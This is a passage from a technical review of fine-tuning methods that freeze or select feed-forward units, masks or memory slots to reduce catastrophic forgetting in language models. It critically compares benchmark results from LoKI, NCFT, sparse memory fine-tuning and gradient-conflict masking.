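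The tests of general abilities were TriviaQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, GSM8K (school maths problems), HumanEval (programming tasks) and IFEval (following instructions). The average loss in the table is the mean of the percentage losses on these six tests, so gains on some tests offset losses on others.

| Method | Weights trained | Function-calling accuracy | TriviaQA | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
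| Original model | – | – | 65.77 | – |
| LoRA | 42 million | 58.32% | 64.63 | 16.11% |
| DoRA | 43 million | 58.90% | 63.97 | 4.92% |
| PiSSA | 42 million | 53.97% | 52.50 | 48.93% |
| LoKI, 10% of rows | 188 million | 56.76% | 65.85 | 0.34% |
| LoKI, 20% of rows | 376 million | 58.16% | 65.60 | 0.93% |
| LoKI, 30% of rows | 563 million | 58.93% | 65.49 | 1.23% |
| LoKI, 30% of rows, with LoRA | 16 million | 57.16% | 64.30 | 1.26% |

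LoKI clearly preserved the model's overall performance better than the other methods did, even though it trained more weights. But most of its advantage over LoRA has little to do with facts. LoRA's score fell from 73.85 to 46.81 on HellaSwag and from 62.98 to 42.78 on WinoGrande, and these two drops account for 71% of its average loss. Guessing on WinoGrande would give about 50, so a score of 42.78 suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. PiSSA's score of 13.18 is even harder to explain as lost knowledge.

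TriviaQA is the most direct test of factual recall in the set. LoRA lost 1.14 points on it, while LoKI with 30% of rows lost 0.28, an advantage of less than one point for LoKI. When Wang and colleagues used LoRA to train LoKI's selected rows, the model lost 1.47 points, more than with ordinary LoRA. The two LoRA runs used different ranks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask, but it provides no evidence that the mask protected facts.

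The results also omit the original model's function-calling accuracy, so it is hard to tell how much each model learned. On one set of single-turn requests, LoRA scored 87.56% and the best LoKI version scored 82.71%. On conversations with several turns, LoKI scored 15.75% to 17.75% and LoRA scored 7.62%. LoKI may have done better on these conversations because it kept more of the original model's conversational ability, rather than because it learned more from the new data.

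The LoRA model came from the ToolACE team, which chose its own training settings. Such choices can make a large difference. DoRA, for example, trained about as many weights as LoRA and reached a similar function-calling accuracy, but its average loss was less than a third of LoRA's.

### Learning to rank search results

The second experiment used Qwen 2.5 0.5B and 2.28 million query-text pairs. The model had to grade each text's relevance to the query from 1 to 7. The retrieval column compares each model with full fine-tuning on how often it ranked a relevant text first.

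| Method | Retrieval, relative to full fine-tuning | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −77.5% | 24.37 | 30.98 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 4.65 | 0.00 | 84.13% |
| DoRA | −10.4% | 19.30 | 22.21 | 12.23% |
| LoKI, 5% of rows | −1.8% | 20.53 | 30.52 | 6.12% |
| LoKI, 10% of rows | −0.5% | 20.53 | 21.53 | 8.86% |
| LoKI, 20% of rows | +0.8% | 19.77 | 33.16 | 1.70% |
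| LoKI, 30% of rows | +2.5% | 20.10 | 38.39 | 0.46% |

LoKI did about as well as full fine-tuning on this task, although it trained at most 31 million of the model's 494 million weights. This is good evidence that training a small share of the feed-forward weights can be enough to teach a model a new skill.

The evidence that LoKI preserved old knowledge is weaker. With 30% of rows trained, the average loss was only 0.46%, but TriviaQA fell from 24.37 to 20.10, a loss of 17.5%. A 23.9% gain on HellaSwag almost cancelled the losses on the other tests, and without it the average loss would be 5.3%. This version of LoKI scored 0.8 points higher than DoRA on TriviaQA, so its advantage in factual recall was again less than one point.

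HellaSwag is a poor test for such a small model, because the original score was only about six points above chance. The fully fine-tuned model scored zero on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and HumanEval, probably because it had learned to answer everything with a relevance grade. If so, the 84.13% loss reflects the form of the answers more than lost knowledge.

Wang and colleagues also varied the learning rate, using $10^{-5}$ when they trained 5% or 10% of rows, $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for 20% and $4 \times 10^{-6}$ for 30%. They suggest that the lower rates explain why training more rows led to smaller losses on general tasks. The full fine-tuning run used a different learning rate from all of these, so its much larger loss cannot be attributed to the lack of a mask alone.

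Both of LoKI's tasks teach a skill and an answer format, but the strongest evidence of forgotten facts comes from models that learn new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues taught a model unfamiliar facts and froze different parts of it, forgetting depended on how many of those facts the model learned. Training only a single attention matrix of each kind preserved the old facts best, but the model learned only 0.5% to 0.6% of the new ones. Training only the feed-forward layers, all of them, caused about as much forgetting as training the whole model. LoKI's results do not show whether training only some of the rows would avoid this forgetting.

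### What happens when the rows are missing

When Wang and colleagues zeroed 1% of the rows in Llama 3.1 8B, removing the highest-scoring rows did more damage on average than removing the lowest-scoring ones. The pattern was different on the individual tests of factual knowledge.

| Test | Original model | Highest-scoring 1% removed | Lowest-scoring 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 65.77 | 62.32 | 62.05 |
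| GSM8K | 84.46 | 15.16 | 57.85 |
| HellaSwag | 73.85 | 23.54 | 73.84 |
| WinoGrande | 62.98 | 60.93 | 60.30 |
| HumanEval | 68.29 | 43.29 | 54.88 |
| IFEval | 79.76 | 59.73 | 74.15 |

The high-scoring rows matter a great deal for maths, HellaSwag and programming. On TriviaQA, however, removing the low-scoring rows did slightly more damage than removing the high-scoring ones. If the scores identified rows that store general knowledge, TriviaQA should have shown one of the largest differences.

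Part of the reason may be that MMLU's multiple-choice format favours rows that help the model pick an option. HellaSwag is also multiple-choice, with four options, and its score fell to about chance without the high-scoring rows. The format can't be the whole explanation, though, because the score fell even further on GSM8K, where the model has to work out a number.

Removing the low-scoring rows also cut the GSM8K score by almost a third, a large drop for rows that LoKI treats as safe to overwrite. The scores may be signed, with some of the lowest-scoring rows being important. But removing any 1% of rows might do similar damage, and there is no comparison with random rows to rule this out.

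### Equal shares for every layer

Wang and colleagues also tested whether giving every layer the same number of trainable rows makes a difference. They trained 10% of the rows in Qwen 2.5 0.5B on the search task, taking either the same number from each layer or the lowest- or highest-scoring rows across the whole model.

| Test | Original model | Lowest-scoring rows, equal shares | Lowest-scoring rows overall | Highest-scoring rows overall |
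|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 24.37 | 20.53 | 9.83 | 11.04 |
| GSM8K | 39.65 | 37.98 | 30.93 | 29.34 |
| HellaSwag | 30.98 | 21.53 | 8.48 | 10.23 |
| WinoGrande | 44.20 | 47.04 | 43.09 | 17.68 |
| HumanEval | 26.83 | 24.39 | 24.39 | 25.00 |
| IFEval | 33.39 | 33.39 | 27.72 | 26.79 |
| Average loss | – | 8.86% | 30.48% | 39.04% |

Spreading the trainable rows across layers made a large difference, including on TriviaQA. The extreme scores are concentrated in certain layers, so selecting rows from the whole model probably changed a few layers heavily and left others almost untouched. There are enough trainable rows to fill more than two whole layers.

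Whether the rows had high or low scores made much less difference. Training the lowest-scoring rows gave a smaller average loss than training the highest-scoring ones (30.48% against 39.04%), but only because of WinoGrande. On the other five tests, the average loss was 36.1% with the lowest-scoring rows and 34.9% with the highest-scoring ones. Training the highest-scoring rows also gave slightly better retrieval.

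These results support equal shares, but they don't show that LoKI should choose low-scoring rows within each layer. Wang and colleagues did not run the obvious control of training the same number of randomly chosen rows in every layer, nor did they train the highest-scoring rows with equal shares. LoKI's good results could therefore come from training a small, evenly spread part of the feed-forward layers at a low learning rate, whichever rows it picks.

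### Better evidence from random masks

Other work has compared score-based masks with random masks of the same size and found that the scores do help. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) trained OLMo 2 chat models on text in five languages, including Nepali and Igbo. They froze the highest-scoring half of the columns in each weight matrix, using scores computed on the model's original instruction data. Freezing columns of $W_{\text{down}}$ protects whole value vectors, whereas LoKI's mask on rows does not.

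With the highest-scoring columns frozen, the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on English chat and instruction tests fell by an average of 5.9%, compared with 34.1% after full fine-tuning. Freezing an equal number of random columns preserved these abilities less well. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose the columns using the same kind of data that had taught the model to chat, which may be why freezing them worked well on chat tests. Protecting facts might require choosing columns using factual prompts.

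Aguilar provides the clearest comparison, with nine runs of each method in the invented-facts experiment on Qwen 3 1.7B. Each mask froze all the attention weights and about 35% of the weights in every feed-forward matrix. Two of the scores were Fisher information and Wanda, which multiplies a weight's size by the typical size of its input. Another was a new score called drift-value:

$$\pi_{ij} = r_i^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]$$

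Here $x_j$ is the input to the weight, and $r_i$ measures how strongly the weight's output affects the next step. Drift-value estimates how much a small change to the weight would disturb the model, so it doesn't depend on the weight's current size. The table gives accuracy on the worst of three multiple-choice tests, on which the original model scored 0.577.

| Feed-forward weights frozen | Accuracy on the worst old test | New facts learned |
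|---|---|---|
| None | 0.356 | 99.0% |
| Random | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| Highest Wanda scores | 0.458 | 98.7% |
| Columns with the highest scores, as in Yamaguchi and colleagues' method | 0.487 | 98.8% |
| Highest drift-value | 0.502 | 99.0% |
| Highest Fisher information | 0.511 | 98.9% |

Random freezing gave a little under half of the improvement that the Fisher mask did. The rest came from choosing the right weights, not from learning less, since the models had learned almost the same share of new facts. Drift-value and Fisher information also beat Wanda, which suggests that a score for freezing should measure sensitivity to small changes and not reward large weights. SNIP also multiplies by the weight's size, as Wanda does, but Aguilar did not test SNIP.

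The benefit of a mask depends on how much accuracy would be lost without it. If $L$ is the drop in accuracy that remains after freezing attention, Aguilar found that a random mask covering a share $f$ of the weights recovers about $fL$, and that choosing the weights by drift-value recovers roughly another $0.32L$. In the Qwen experiment, $L$ is 0.221, so the rule predicts a gain of 0.078 from the random mask and a further 0.071 from choosing by drift-value. The actual gains were 0.070 and 0.076. If accuracy would fall by only one point without a mask, the rule predicts that choosing by drift-value would recover about a third of a point, which is too little to detect in single runs like those of Li and colleagues.

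These masks froze individual weights. Aguilar found no such advantage from freezing whole hidden units. The old tests used multiple-choice questions about commonsense and science, so they are better evidence that a scored mask can preserve general performance than that it can keep a model from forgetting particular facts.

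## Experiments that train only selected units

Several methods score units on the new material, train only the highest-scoring ones and freeze the rest. This freezes most of the feed-forward weights, often 90% or more, without requiring a list of the old facts to protect.

The two recipes can treat the same unit in opposite ways. Suppose a unit fires on questions about capital cities. It helps the model answer "Dublin", and training it could also readily help the model learn the capital of an invented country. Choosing units by their scores on old facts would mean freezing this one, while choosing them by their scores on the new facts would mean training it.

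| The unit matters to | Freeze what the old facts need | Train what the new material needs |
|---|---|---|
| Old facts only | Frozen | Frozen |
| New material only | Trained | Trained |
| Both | Frozen | Trained |
| Neither | Trained | Frozen |

Units that matter to both the old and new material are probably common when the new material consists of facts. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, for example, a unit that responds strongly to "Bergadena" is likely to respond to "Milan" too. Training the units best suited to a new fact could therefore do the most damage to related old facts.

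These methods also train far fewer weights than full fine-tuning, which may reduce forgetting regardless of which units they select. Comparing them with a run that trains the same number of randomly chosen units would help show whether the selection itself matters.

### Units chosen for a task

In *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, Leng and Xiong (2024) scored units by the absolute value of activation times gradient on a task's data and called the top 10% task-specific. They then trained only those units in Llama 2 7B. The table gives averages over six classification tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and six text-generation tasks.

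| Llama 2 7B | Classification | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.3 | 19.8 |
| Random 10% trained | 54.8 | 22.5 |
| Task-specific 10% trained | 83.2 | 37.0 |

The units selected by score were clearly good for learning, but the result for random units is suspiciously low. A tenth of this model's feed-forward weights is roughly 430 million, ten times as many as were trained with LoRA in the function-calling experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. Training rows with low scores also worked well for LoKI's search task. The random units may have needed a higher learning rate or more steps.

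The same units also matter when a trained model performs the tasks. Switching off the task-specific 10% cut average classification accuracy from 87.7 to 76.0, while switching off a random 10% cut it to 84.8.

Leng and Xiong turned this into a method for learning tasks in sequence, neuron-level continuous fine-tuning (NCFT), which trains only the current task's units. A weighted version also adjusts the units during inference based on how similar the tasks are. They compared both with O-LoRA, which gives each task a low-rank update at right angles to the earlier ones. The table shows average accuracy across all tasks after training on the last one, for a standard benchmark and one with more tasks.

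| Method | Standard sequence | Longer sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, one task after another | 47.1 | 34.6 |
| LoRA, one task after another | 53.8 | 47.7 |
| NCFT | 71.3 | 70.0 |
| Weighted NCFT | 73.3 | 72.0 |
| O-LoRA | 76.1 | 71.6 |
| A separate model for each task | 77.2 | 84.5 |

NCFT did much better than ordinary sequential training and about as well as O-LoRA on the longer sequence. But O-LoRA doesn't select units, so selection isn't the only way to get this result. The comparison also lacks a run that trained random units at each stage. The gap between NCFT and separate models grew from 5.9 points on the shorter sequence to 14.5 on the longer one.

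Part of that gap may come from shared units. NCFT freezes everything outside the current task's set, but the next task can select some of the same units and retrain them. Leng and Xiong report that the overlap between units selected for training tasks and for test tasks rises from 20.8% to 84.5% as the share of units selected rises from 10% to 50%. But they also found that greater overlap usually went with better performance on tasks the model had not trained on.

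The main limitation of these scores for the argument about facts is that they measure forgetting only on tasks the model learned earlier in the same sequence. A model could score 71.3 and still have forgotten half the capital cities it knew from pretraining.

### Selected units against random ones

Wu and colleagues tested general abilities their models had before fine-tuning. Their method, Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning, trains units whose activation is steady across the new task's prompts. The share of units selected varies with the model and the task, from 1.19% for Mistral 7B on biomedical instructions to 17.03% for the same model on school maths problems.

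The method has two other parts. One chooses training examples by averaging the selected units' activations on each example, ranking the examples and keeping those in the middle. The other is an activation-alignment loss, which switches on once the ordinary loss $L_{\text{ce}}$ has dropped below a threshold $\gamma$, set at 0.04:

$$L = L_{\text{ce}} + \mathbf{1}[L_{\text{ce}} < \gamma]\;\lVert \omega(x) - C\rVert^2$$

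Here $\omega(x)$ lists the feed-forward activations on example $x$, and $C$ is their average over the selected examples in the original model.

Using one average for every example is an odd choice. Suppose a unit's original activation is 4 on half of the examples and 0 on the other half. The average is 2, so the loss penalises the unit for keeping its original activations, and would be lowest if the unit's activation were 2 on every example, which would erase the difference between the two halves. The average also comes from the new task's data, so it doesn't represent how the units behave on old facts.

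Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three models separately on school maths, dialogue summaries and biomedical instructions. They measured general ability by the average score on MMLU, BBH (a set of reasoning tasks) and TyDiQA (questions in many languages). They also tested neuron selection on its own against random selection and three rivals:

- NCFT, with its activation-times-gradient score.
- NeFT, which fully fine-tunes a copy of the model and then picks the neurons whose weights changed direction most.
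- MathNeuro, which picks weights with high Wanda scores on maths and discards those that also score highly on general text.

The table shows their average results with the full datasets. The column for new tasks mixes accuracy with a measure of word overlap, so it only roughly indicates how much the models learned.

| Trained | New tasks, all models | General, Qwen 2.5 7B | General, Llama 3.1 8B | General, Mistral 7B |
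|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 27.2 | 68.6 | 66.9 | 60.6 |
| All weights | 50.1 | 58.0 | 50.3 | 24.7 |
| Random units | 38.1 | 63.1 | 56.2 | 32.8 |
| MathNeuro | 47.9 | 63.6 | 56.1 | 35.2 |
| NeFT | 49.5 | 63.2 | 57.5 | 33.9 |
| NCFT | 50.6 | 64.0 | 56.5 | 34.9 |
| Steady units | 51.4 | 67.4 | 61.1 | 37.5 |
| Steady units with alignment loss | 52.5 | 65.6 | 60.0 | 38.9 |

The complete method kept about 10 more points of general performance on average than full fine-tuning, and it learned slightly more. That is a large improvement, but the comparison with random units changes how to interpret it.

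Selecting units by any of the three rival scores instead of at random made a big difference to learning but almost none to forgetting. Training random units preserved general performance better than training units chosen by a rival score in 12 of 27 comparisons, but the models trained this way also learned much less, and a model that learns less usually forgets less. NCFT matched full fine-tuning on the new tasks while keeping about 7.5 more points of general performance. Choosing units by their importance to the new task therefore gives a better trade-off between learning and forgetting, although it doesn't seem to avoid the units that old abilities depend on.

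Training steady units preserved more general performance than training random units in all nine combinations of model and task. The number of trained units may explain some of this advantage. When Wu and colleagues used NCFT to train the shares of units chosen by their own method, it learned more than with its usual share in eight of the nine combinations, and more than steady-unit training in three. They don't report general performance for these runs, so steady-unit training may have caused less forgetting simply because fewer units were trained in some cases.

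Adding the alignment loss to full fine-tuning raised general scores by about 7 points in both Qwen and Llama, but adding it to neuron selection lowered them in both of those models and raised them only in Mistral. This may be because freezing most units leaves little drift for the loss to prevent.

Using the method to choose training examples, instead of picking them at random, also had only a small effect on general scores. After full fine-tuning on a tenth of the biomedical data, Qwen scored 63.3 on the general tests with chosen examples and 62.3 with random ones.

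LoRA is again highly competitive. In Qwen, the best of three LoRA variants averaged 65.2 on the general tests, compared with 65.6 for the complete method and 67.4 for steady units alone. LoRA could therefore provide most of the improvement over full fine-tuning without requiring any units to be scored.

These general scores are also a poor measure of lost facts, because a model can lose points by choosing the same option for most questions. After full fine-tuning on the biomedical instructions, the models lost 50.7 points on MMLU's college biology questions, while the share of questions on which they chose option B rose from 23.9% to 71.5%. Wu and colleagues report that their method limited the loss to 2 points in two models and 5.3 in Mistral. But Mistral's score on all of MMLU fell from 61.7 to 34.9 with their method, so the biology result is not typical.

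### Training the units that hold the old facts

A more direct test of the freezing argument is to train the units that freezing would protect. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) did this with degenerate knowledge neurons, groups of units that can each support the same fact.

The researchers first used integrated gradients to find knowledge neurons, then grouped them by the strength of the connections between them. A group qualified if it could support the answer alone with a probability of at least 0.3. Groups could be any size, whereas the team's earlier search was for pairs.

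The facts came from TempLAMA, a dataset of facts with dates, such as which team an athlete plays for. Chen and colleagues found the units for facts dated 2018. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B on the same kinds of facts dated 2019, with false answers so that the models wouldn't already know them. GPT-4 rewrote the new facts as ordinary prose.

With full fine-tuning, about 80% of the degenerate neurons in GPT-2 and 82% in Llama 2 were among the units whose weights changed most. The figures were 61% and 52% for other knowledge neurons, and 3.2% and 0.6% for random units. Chen and colleagues conclude that models use degenerate neurons to learn new facts.

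The percentages support a narrower claim, because they give the share of degenerate neurons that changed a lot, not the share of large changes that occurred in degenerate neurons. If 80 of a model's 100 degenerate neurons are among 1,000 units that change a lot, the overlap is 80%, but 92% of the heavily changed units are not degenerate neurons. The changes in degenerate neurons are also unsurprising. The new facts have the same relations and many of the same subjects as the old ones, so these neurons are likely to be active during training and to receive large gradients.

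Chen and colleagues first made sure that the models knew the old facts. They then trained only the degenerate neurons and froze everything else. They repeated this with the same number of other knowledge neurons and with the same number of random units.

| Trained | GPT-2, new facts | GPT-2, old facts | Llama 2, new facts | Llama 2, new facts reworded | Llama 2, old facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
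| All weights | 62.9% | 19.0% | 69.2% | 59.9% | 35.7% |
| Random units | 13.2% | 40.9% | 48.0% | 41.0% | 48.0% |
| Other knowledge neurons | 54.7% | 50.1% | 64.7% | 51.9% | 60.8% |
| Degenerate knowledge neurons | 57.8% | 53.2% | 68.2% | 59.9% | 62.9% |

Training only these units was the best choice for preserving the old facts. In Llama 2, it preserved 14.9 points more than training random units did, and the model also learned far more of the new facts. This suggests that overwriting these units is not the main cause of forgetting, because if it were, training only them should have been the worst choice for the old facts.

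The optimizer may be part of the reason, since AdamW takes almost full-sized steps even when gradients are tiny, as long as they are steady. Chen and colleagues trained for 50 passes through the data, which gives the weights plenty of time to drift. Random units have little influence on the new answers, so their weights might have to move a long way to change those answers, disturbing the model's other outputs. Units that already influence the right kind of answer can fit the new facts with smaller changes.

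The models also seem to have kept the old and new answers separate. Llama 2's two accuracies add up to 131%. If both tests cover the same facts, the model must have given the 2018 answer to one question and the invented 2019 answer to the other for at least 31% of those facts. Training can change a unit's weights without erasing what the unit did before, as long as the unit can respond differently to the two prompts.

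This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the freezing argument, but the experiment is narrow. The old facts closely match the new ones, and it doesn't test unrelated facts, such as capitals. Even the best method left Llama 2 unable to answer 37% of the old questions. No run tested the argument's actual proposal, which is to freeze the degenerate neurons and train everything else.

### Choosing units that old text rarely uses

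Scoring units on the new material alone can't show which of them also matter for the old material. MathNeuro compares the two and excludes weights that matter for general text. In Wu and colleagues' maths experiments, training its selection preserved 3.7 points more general performance than training random units in Qwen and 0.9 more in Llama, but 0.2 less in Mistral.

In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) look for neurons specific to one programming language. They score each neuron on each language by multiplying the size of its activation by the size of its gradient. A neuron counts as specific to Python only if its Python score is at least 1.5 times its score for any other language. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gave 4,656 neurons for Python and 315 for Go, including some in attention layers. They report that training such neurons mitigates forgetting and outperforms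 LoRA at generating code. The comparison covers only five programming languages, so a neuron counted as specific to one of them could still matter for facts in English prose.

The strongest results come from changing the architecture. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a model in which a memory layer replaces one of the feed-forward layers. A memory layer also has keys and values, but it has far more of them and uses very few at a time. For each token, it finds the $k$ keys that best match a query vector $q$ and adds up their values:

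$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} s_i\, v_i, \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}(k_i \cdot q)$$

The softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and a gate then adjusts the result. Keys outside the top $k$ contribute nothing, so their value vectors get no gradient. An ordinary feed-forward layer is much less sparse.

The main model had 1.3 billion parameters and 22 layers. Its memory layer, the twelfth, had a million slots, each with a value vector of 1,024 numbers. Four separate lookups each chose 32 slots per token.

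This sparsity was not enough by itself. When Lin and colleagues trained every slot that the new text used, the model still forgot a great deal, perhaps because some of those slots handle grammar or broad topics. They therefore ranked the slots with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find words typical of one document and rare in others:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

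Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the current batch uses slot $i$, $B$ is a set of 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text, and $b(i)$ is the number of those batches that use the slot.

Suppose a batch makes 10,000 lookups. One slot accounts for 400 of them, but all 1,000 background batches also use it, so its logarithm is $\log(1001/1001) = 0$ and its score is zero. Another slot accounts for only 10 lookups but never appears in the background text, so its score is $0.001 \times \log 1001 \approx 0.007$. The method trains the second slot and not the first, even though the new fact triggers 40 times as many lookups of the first.

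At each step, the method trains the value vectors of the 500 highest-scoring slots, or 512,000 numbers, and freezes everything else, including the keys. A slot scores zero if the current batch does not use it.

In the main test, the model learned 1,000 facts from TriviaQA one at a time, each from a batch of paraphrases. Lin and colleagues then measured its forgetting with Natural Questions, a test of general factual knowledge. At a similar level of new learning, its score fell by the following amounts.

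| Method | Drop in Natural Questions score |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

This is much closer to testing for forgotten facts than the general benchmarks are, because both the new material and the test consist of facts. Sparse memory fine-tuning still gave the best combinations of learning and remembering when Lin and colleagues varied the learning rates, the LoRA ranks and the number of trained slots.

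The three methods also differ in ways other than which weights they train. Sparse memory fine-tuning needs a model pretrained with a memory layer, and that model started with a higher score than the ordinary one. It also used plain gradient descent, while the others used AdamW with weight decay. The optimizer explains only part of the gap in forgetting, because sparse memory fine-tuning still forgot less when all three methods used AdamW, and plain gradient descent gave the other two no similar benefit. Full fine-tuning also does unusually badly when it learns one fact at a time, and it did better when the training text was more varied.

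The best evidence that the choice of slots matters comes from comparisons within the memory model. With the same number of slots, ranking them only by how often the new text used them led to similar learning but more forgetting than ranking them by TF-IDF. With just 50 slots, the gap in forgetting widened, and the model also learned less with the simpler ranking. The architecture was the same, so TF-IDF's comparison with old text must have made the difference.

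In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) tried to add the method to an existing model. They replaced three feed-forward layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with new memory layers, trained these on general instructions until the model worked again, and then taught it facts from TriviaQA or SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. Full fine-tuning raised the loss on maths problems in both cases, but the sparse method caused less forgetting.

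They also tested a second score, based on how surprising a slot's use is. If $p(i)$ is the slot's share of the lookups in the batch and $q(i)$ its share in background text, the score is roughly

$$p(i)\,\log\frac{p(i)}{q(i)}$$

TF-IDF also multiplies $p(i)$ by a logarithm that shrinks as background use grows. The new score puts $p(i)$ inside the logarithm too, which gives extra weight to slots that the batch uses heavily. TF-IDF preserved old answers better when the model learned from TriviaQA, but the new score worked better with SimpleQA.

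This experiment supports the method less strongly than the original experiment does. Full fine-tuning learned relatively little in the time allowed, so the methods are not matched on new learning. Replacing the layers also discarded their original weights. If those layers held facts, the model lost them before the comparison began, and brief training on general instructions is unlikely to have restored them all.

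### How much room is left

A masking method that works for one round of fine-tuning may leave too few trainable units after ten. If each round permanently freezes 10% of all units, chosen at random, about 65% are frozen after ten rounds and 88% after twenty. The frozen share grows more slowly if the rounds tend to freeze the same units.

Protecting facts one by one would quickly use up the available units. At about 28 units per fact, as in the work on factual recall, Llama 3 8B would run out of separate sets after about 16,000 facts. Facts must share units on a large scale, so freezing the units for one fact also restricts how training can change many others.

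Vahedifar and colleagues tested accumulating masks on image classifiers. After each task, their method freezes the most important filters and adds them to the mask, so later tasks can use those filters but not change them. In these networks, the important filters for two tasks typically overlapped, with a Jaccard index of 0.3 to 0.5. This means that 30% to 50% of the filters important to either task were important to both. If the two sets were the same size, each task shared about half to two-thirds of its important filters with the other.

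Letting new tasks reuse frozen filters without changing them avoids the choice between freezing and training. Performance got much worse when Vahedifar and colleagues stopped new tasks from using frozen filters, and it also dropped sharply when they let even 1% to 5% of the frozen weights change.

The network could still learn new tasks at the end of a ten-task sequence. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, accuracy just after training on each task was 90.0% for the first and between 76.6% and 84.3% for the others, with the highest of these on the last. On ImageNet, accuracy fell as the number of tasks grew, from 57.8% with 10 tasks to 50.5% with 20 and 40.2% with 50.

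That decline most likely happened because each task had less of the network to learn with, though each also had fewer training images. Forgetting can't explain it, because these networks forgot nothing when they were given each image's task during testing. The individual tasks weren't harder either, since splitting 1,000 classes into 50 tasks leaves only 20 classes to choose from in each, compared with 100 when there are 10 tasks.

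The network avoids forgetting only when it is given that label. Without it, accuracy on the first CIFAR-100 task fell from 90.0% to 33.5% over the ten tasks, even though the filters for that task were frozen, because the network had to choose among all the classes it had learned. Language models face the same difficulty, since someone who asks for the capital of Ireland doesn't say which round of training taught the model the answer.

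Sparse memory has more room, but its capacity is still limited. A thousand facts with 500 slots each could take up half of a million-slot memory if no slot were used twice. Lin and colleagues also keep the background counts fixed during fine-tuning, so a slot that was just updated to store a new fact is still treated as unused. As a result, the method protects knowledge from before fine-tuning better than facts added during it. Adding recent facts to the background text would protect them too, but it would leave fewer slots for later facts.

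Freezing also makes it harder to correct a fact that has changed or was wrong when the model learned it. If frozen units support a former prime minister's name, other units have to outweigh them before the model gives the new name. The old name may reappear whenever a prompt activates the frozen units but not the others.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that freezing a fact's neurons makes the fact harder to update. When they trained random units, which left nearly all of the old facts' neurons frozen, GPT-2 learned 13.2% of the changed facts, compared with 57.8% when it could change the degenerate neurons. For Llama 2, the figures were 48.0% and 68.2%. A mask would protect the same units that make a fact easiest to revise, so an engineer has to decide in advance which facts should stay fixed.

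## Choosing neurons by gradient conflict instead of importance

An importance score measures how much a model's recall of a fact depends on a weight, but not whether fine-tuning will push that weight in a harmful direction. A model can rely heavily on a weight to recall an old fact, and the weight can still be safe to train if the new data moves it in a direction that preserves that recall.

### The sign of the product

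Let $g^{\text{old}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the old facts and $g^{\text{new}}$ the gradient of the loss on the new material. Plain gradient descent moves weight $j$ by $-\eta\,g^{\text{new}}_j$. If the step is small, each weight changes the old loss by its old gradient times the distance it moves, so the total change is

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \sum_j g^{\text{old}}_j\, g^{\text{new}}_j$$

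Updating a weight lowers the old loss if its two gradients have the same sign and raises it if they have opposite signs. In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) multiplied the gradients of two training examples weight by weight and summed the products. They called a positive sum transfer, because learning one example helps with the other, and a negative sum interference.

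Suppose a model has three weights and a learning rate of 0.1. A weight's importance here is the absolute value of the product of the weight and its old gradient, as in SNIP.

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Old gradient | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| New gradient | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Importance | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Product of the gradients | 0.05 | −0.24 | −0.06 |

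The products add up to −0.25, so training all three weights raises the old loss by 0.025. By the same reasoning, the new loss changes by $-\eta$ times the sum of the squared new gradients of the trained weights.

| Frozen | Change in old loss | Change in new loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.025 | −0.065 |
| First weight (most important) | +0.030 | −0.040 |
| Second and third weights (conflicting) | −0.005 | −0.025 |

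Freezing the most important weight makes forgetting worse, because that weight's update was the only one helping the old facts. Freezing the two conflicting weights makes the loss on the old facts fall instead of rise, but it also prevents more than half of the new learning.

Other importance scores do better in this example. Fisher information squares the old gradient, so it ranks the second weight first, and freezing that weight limits the rise to 0.001. A large old gradient means that moving the weight in the wrong direction will do a lot of damage, so it is a sensible guide before anyone knows which way the new data will move the weights. An engineer can also compute importance before the new data exist, whereas conflict depends on both datasets.

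### Collaborative Neural Learning

*Learning the Mechanism of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and two other Chinese universities, turns the formula into a training method called Collaborative Neural Learning (CNL). CNL freezes "conflicting neurons", whose two gradients have opposite signs, and trains the remaining "collaborative neurons". A neuron here is a single weight, so one hidden unit can contain both kinds. The method doesn't search for knowledge neurons.

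With the conflicting weights frozen, the change in the old loss is

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta \sum_{j:\; g^{\text{old}}_j g^{\text{new}}_j \ge 0} g^{\text{old}}_j\, g^{\text{new}}_j \;\le\; 0$$

No term in the sum is negative, so the old loss can't rise. The proof assumes an infinitesimal learning rate and exact knowledge of the old material that the model has mastered. With momentum, Adam or AdamW, the method compares the old gradient with the optimizer's final update and masks that update instead of the new gradient.

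The guarantee covers the average loss on the old facts, not the loss on each one. Suppose two old facts have gradients of 3 and −1 for the same weight, which average 1. If the new gradient is also 1, CNL trains the weight and the average loss falls, but the loss on the second fact rises.

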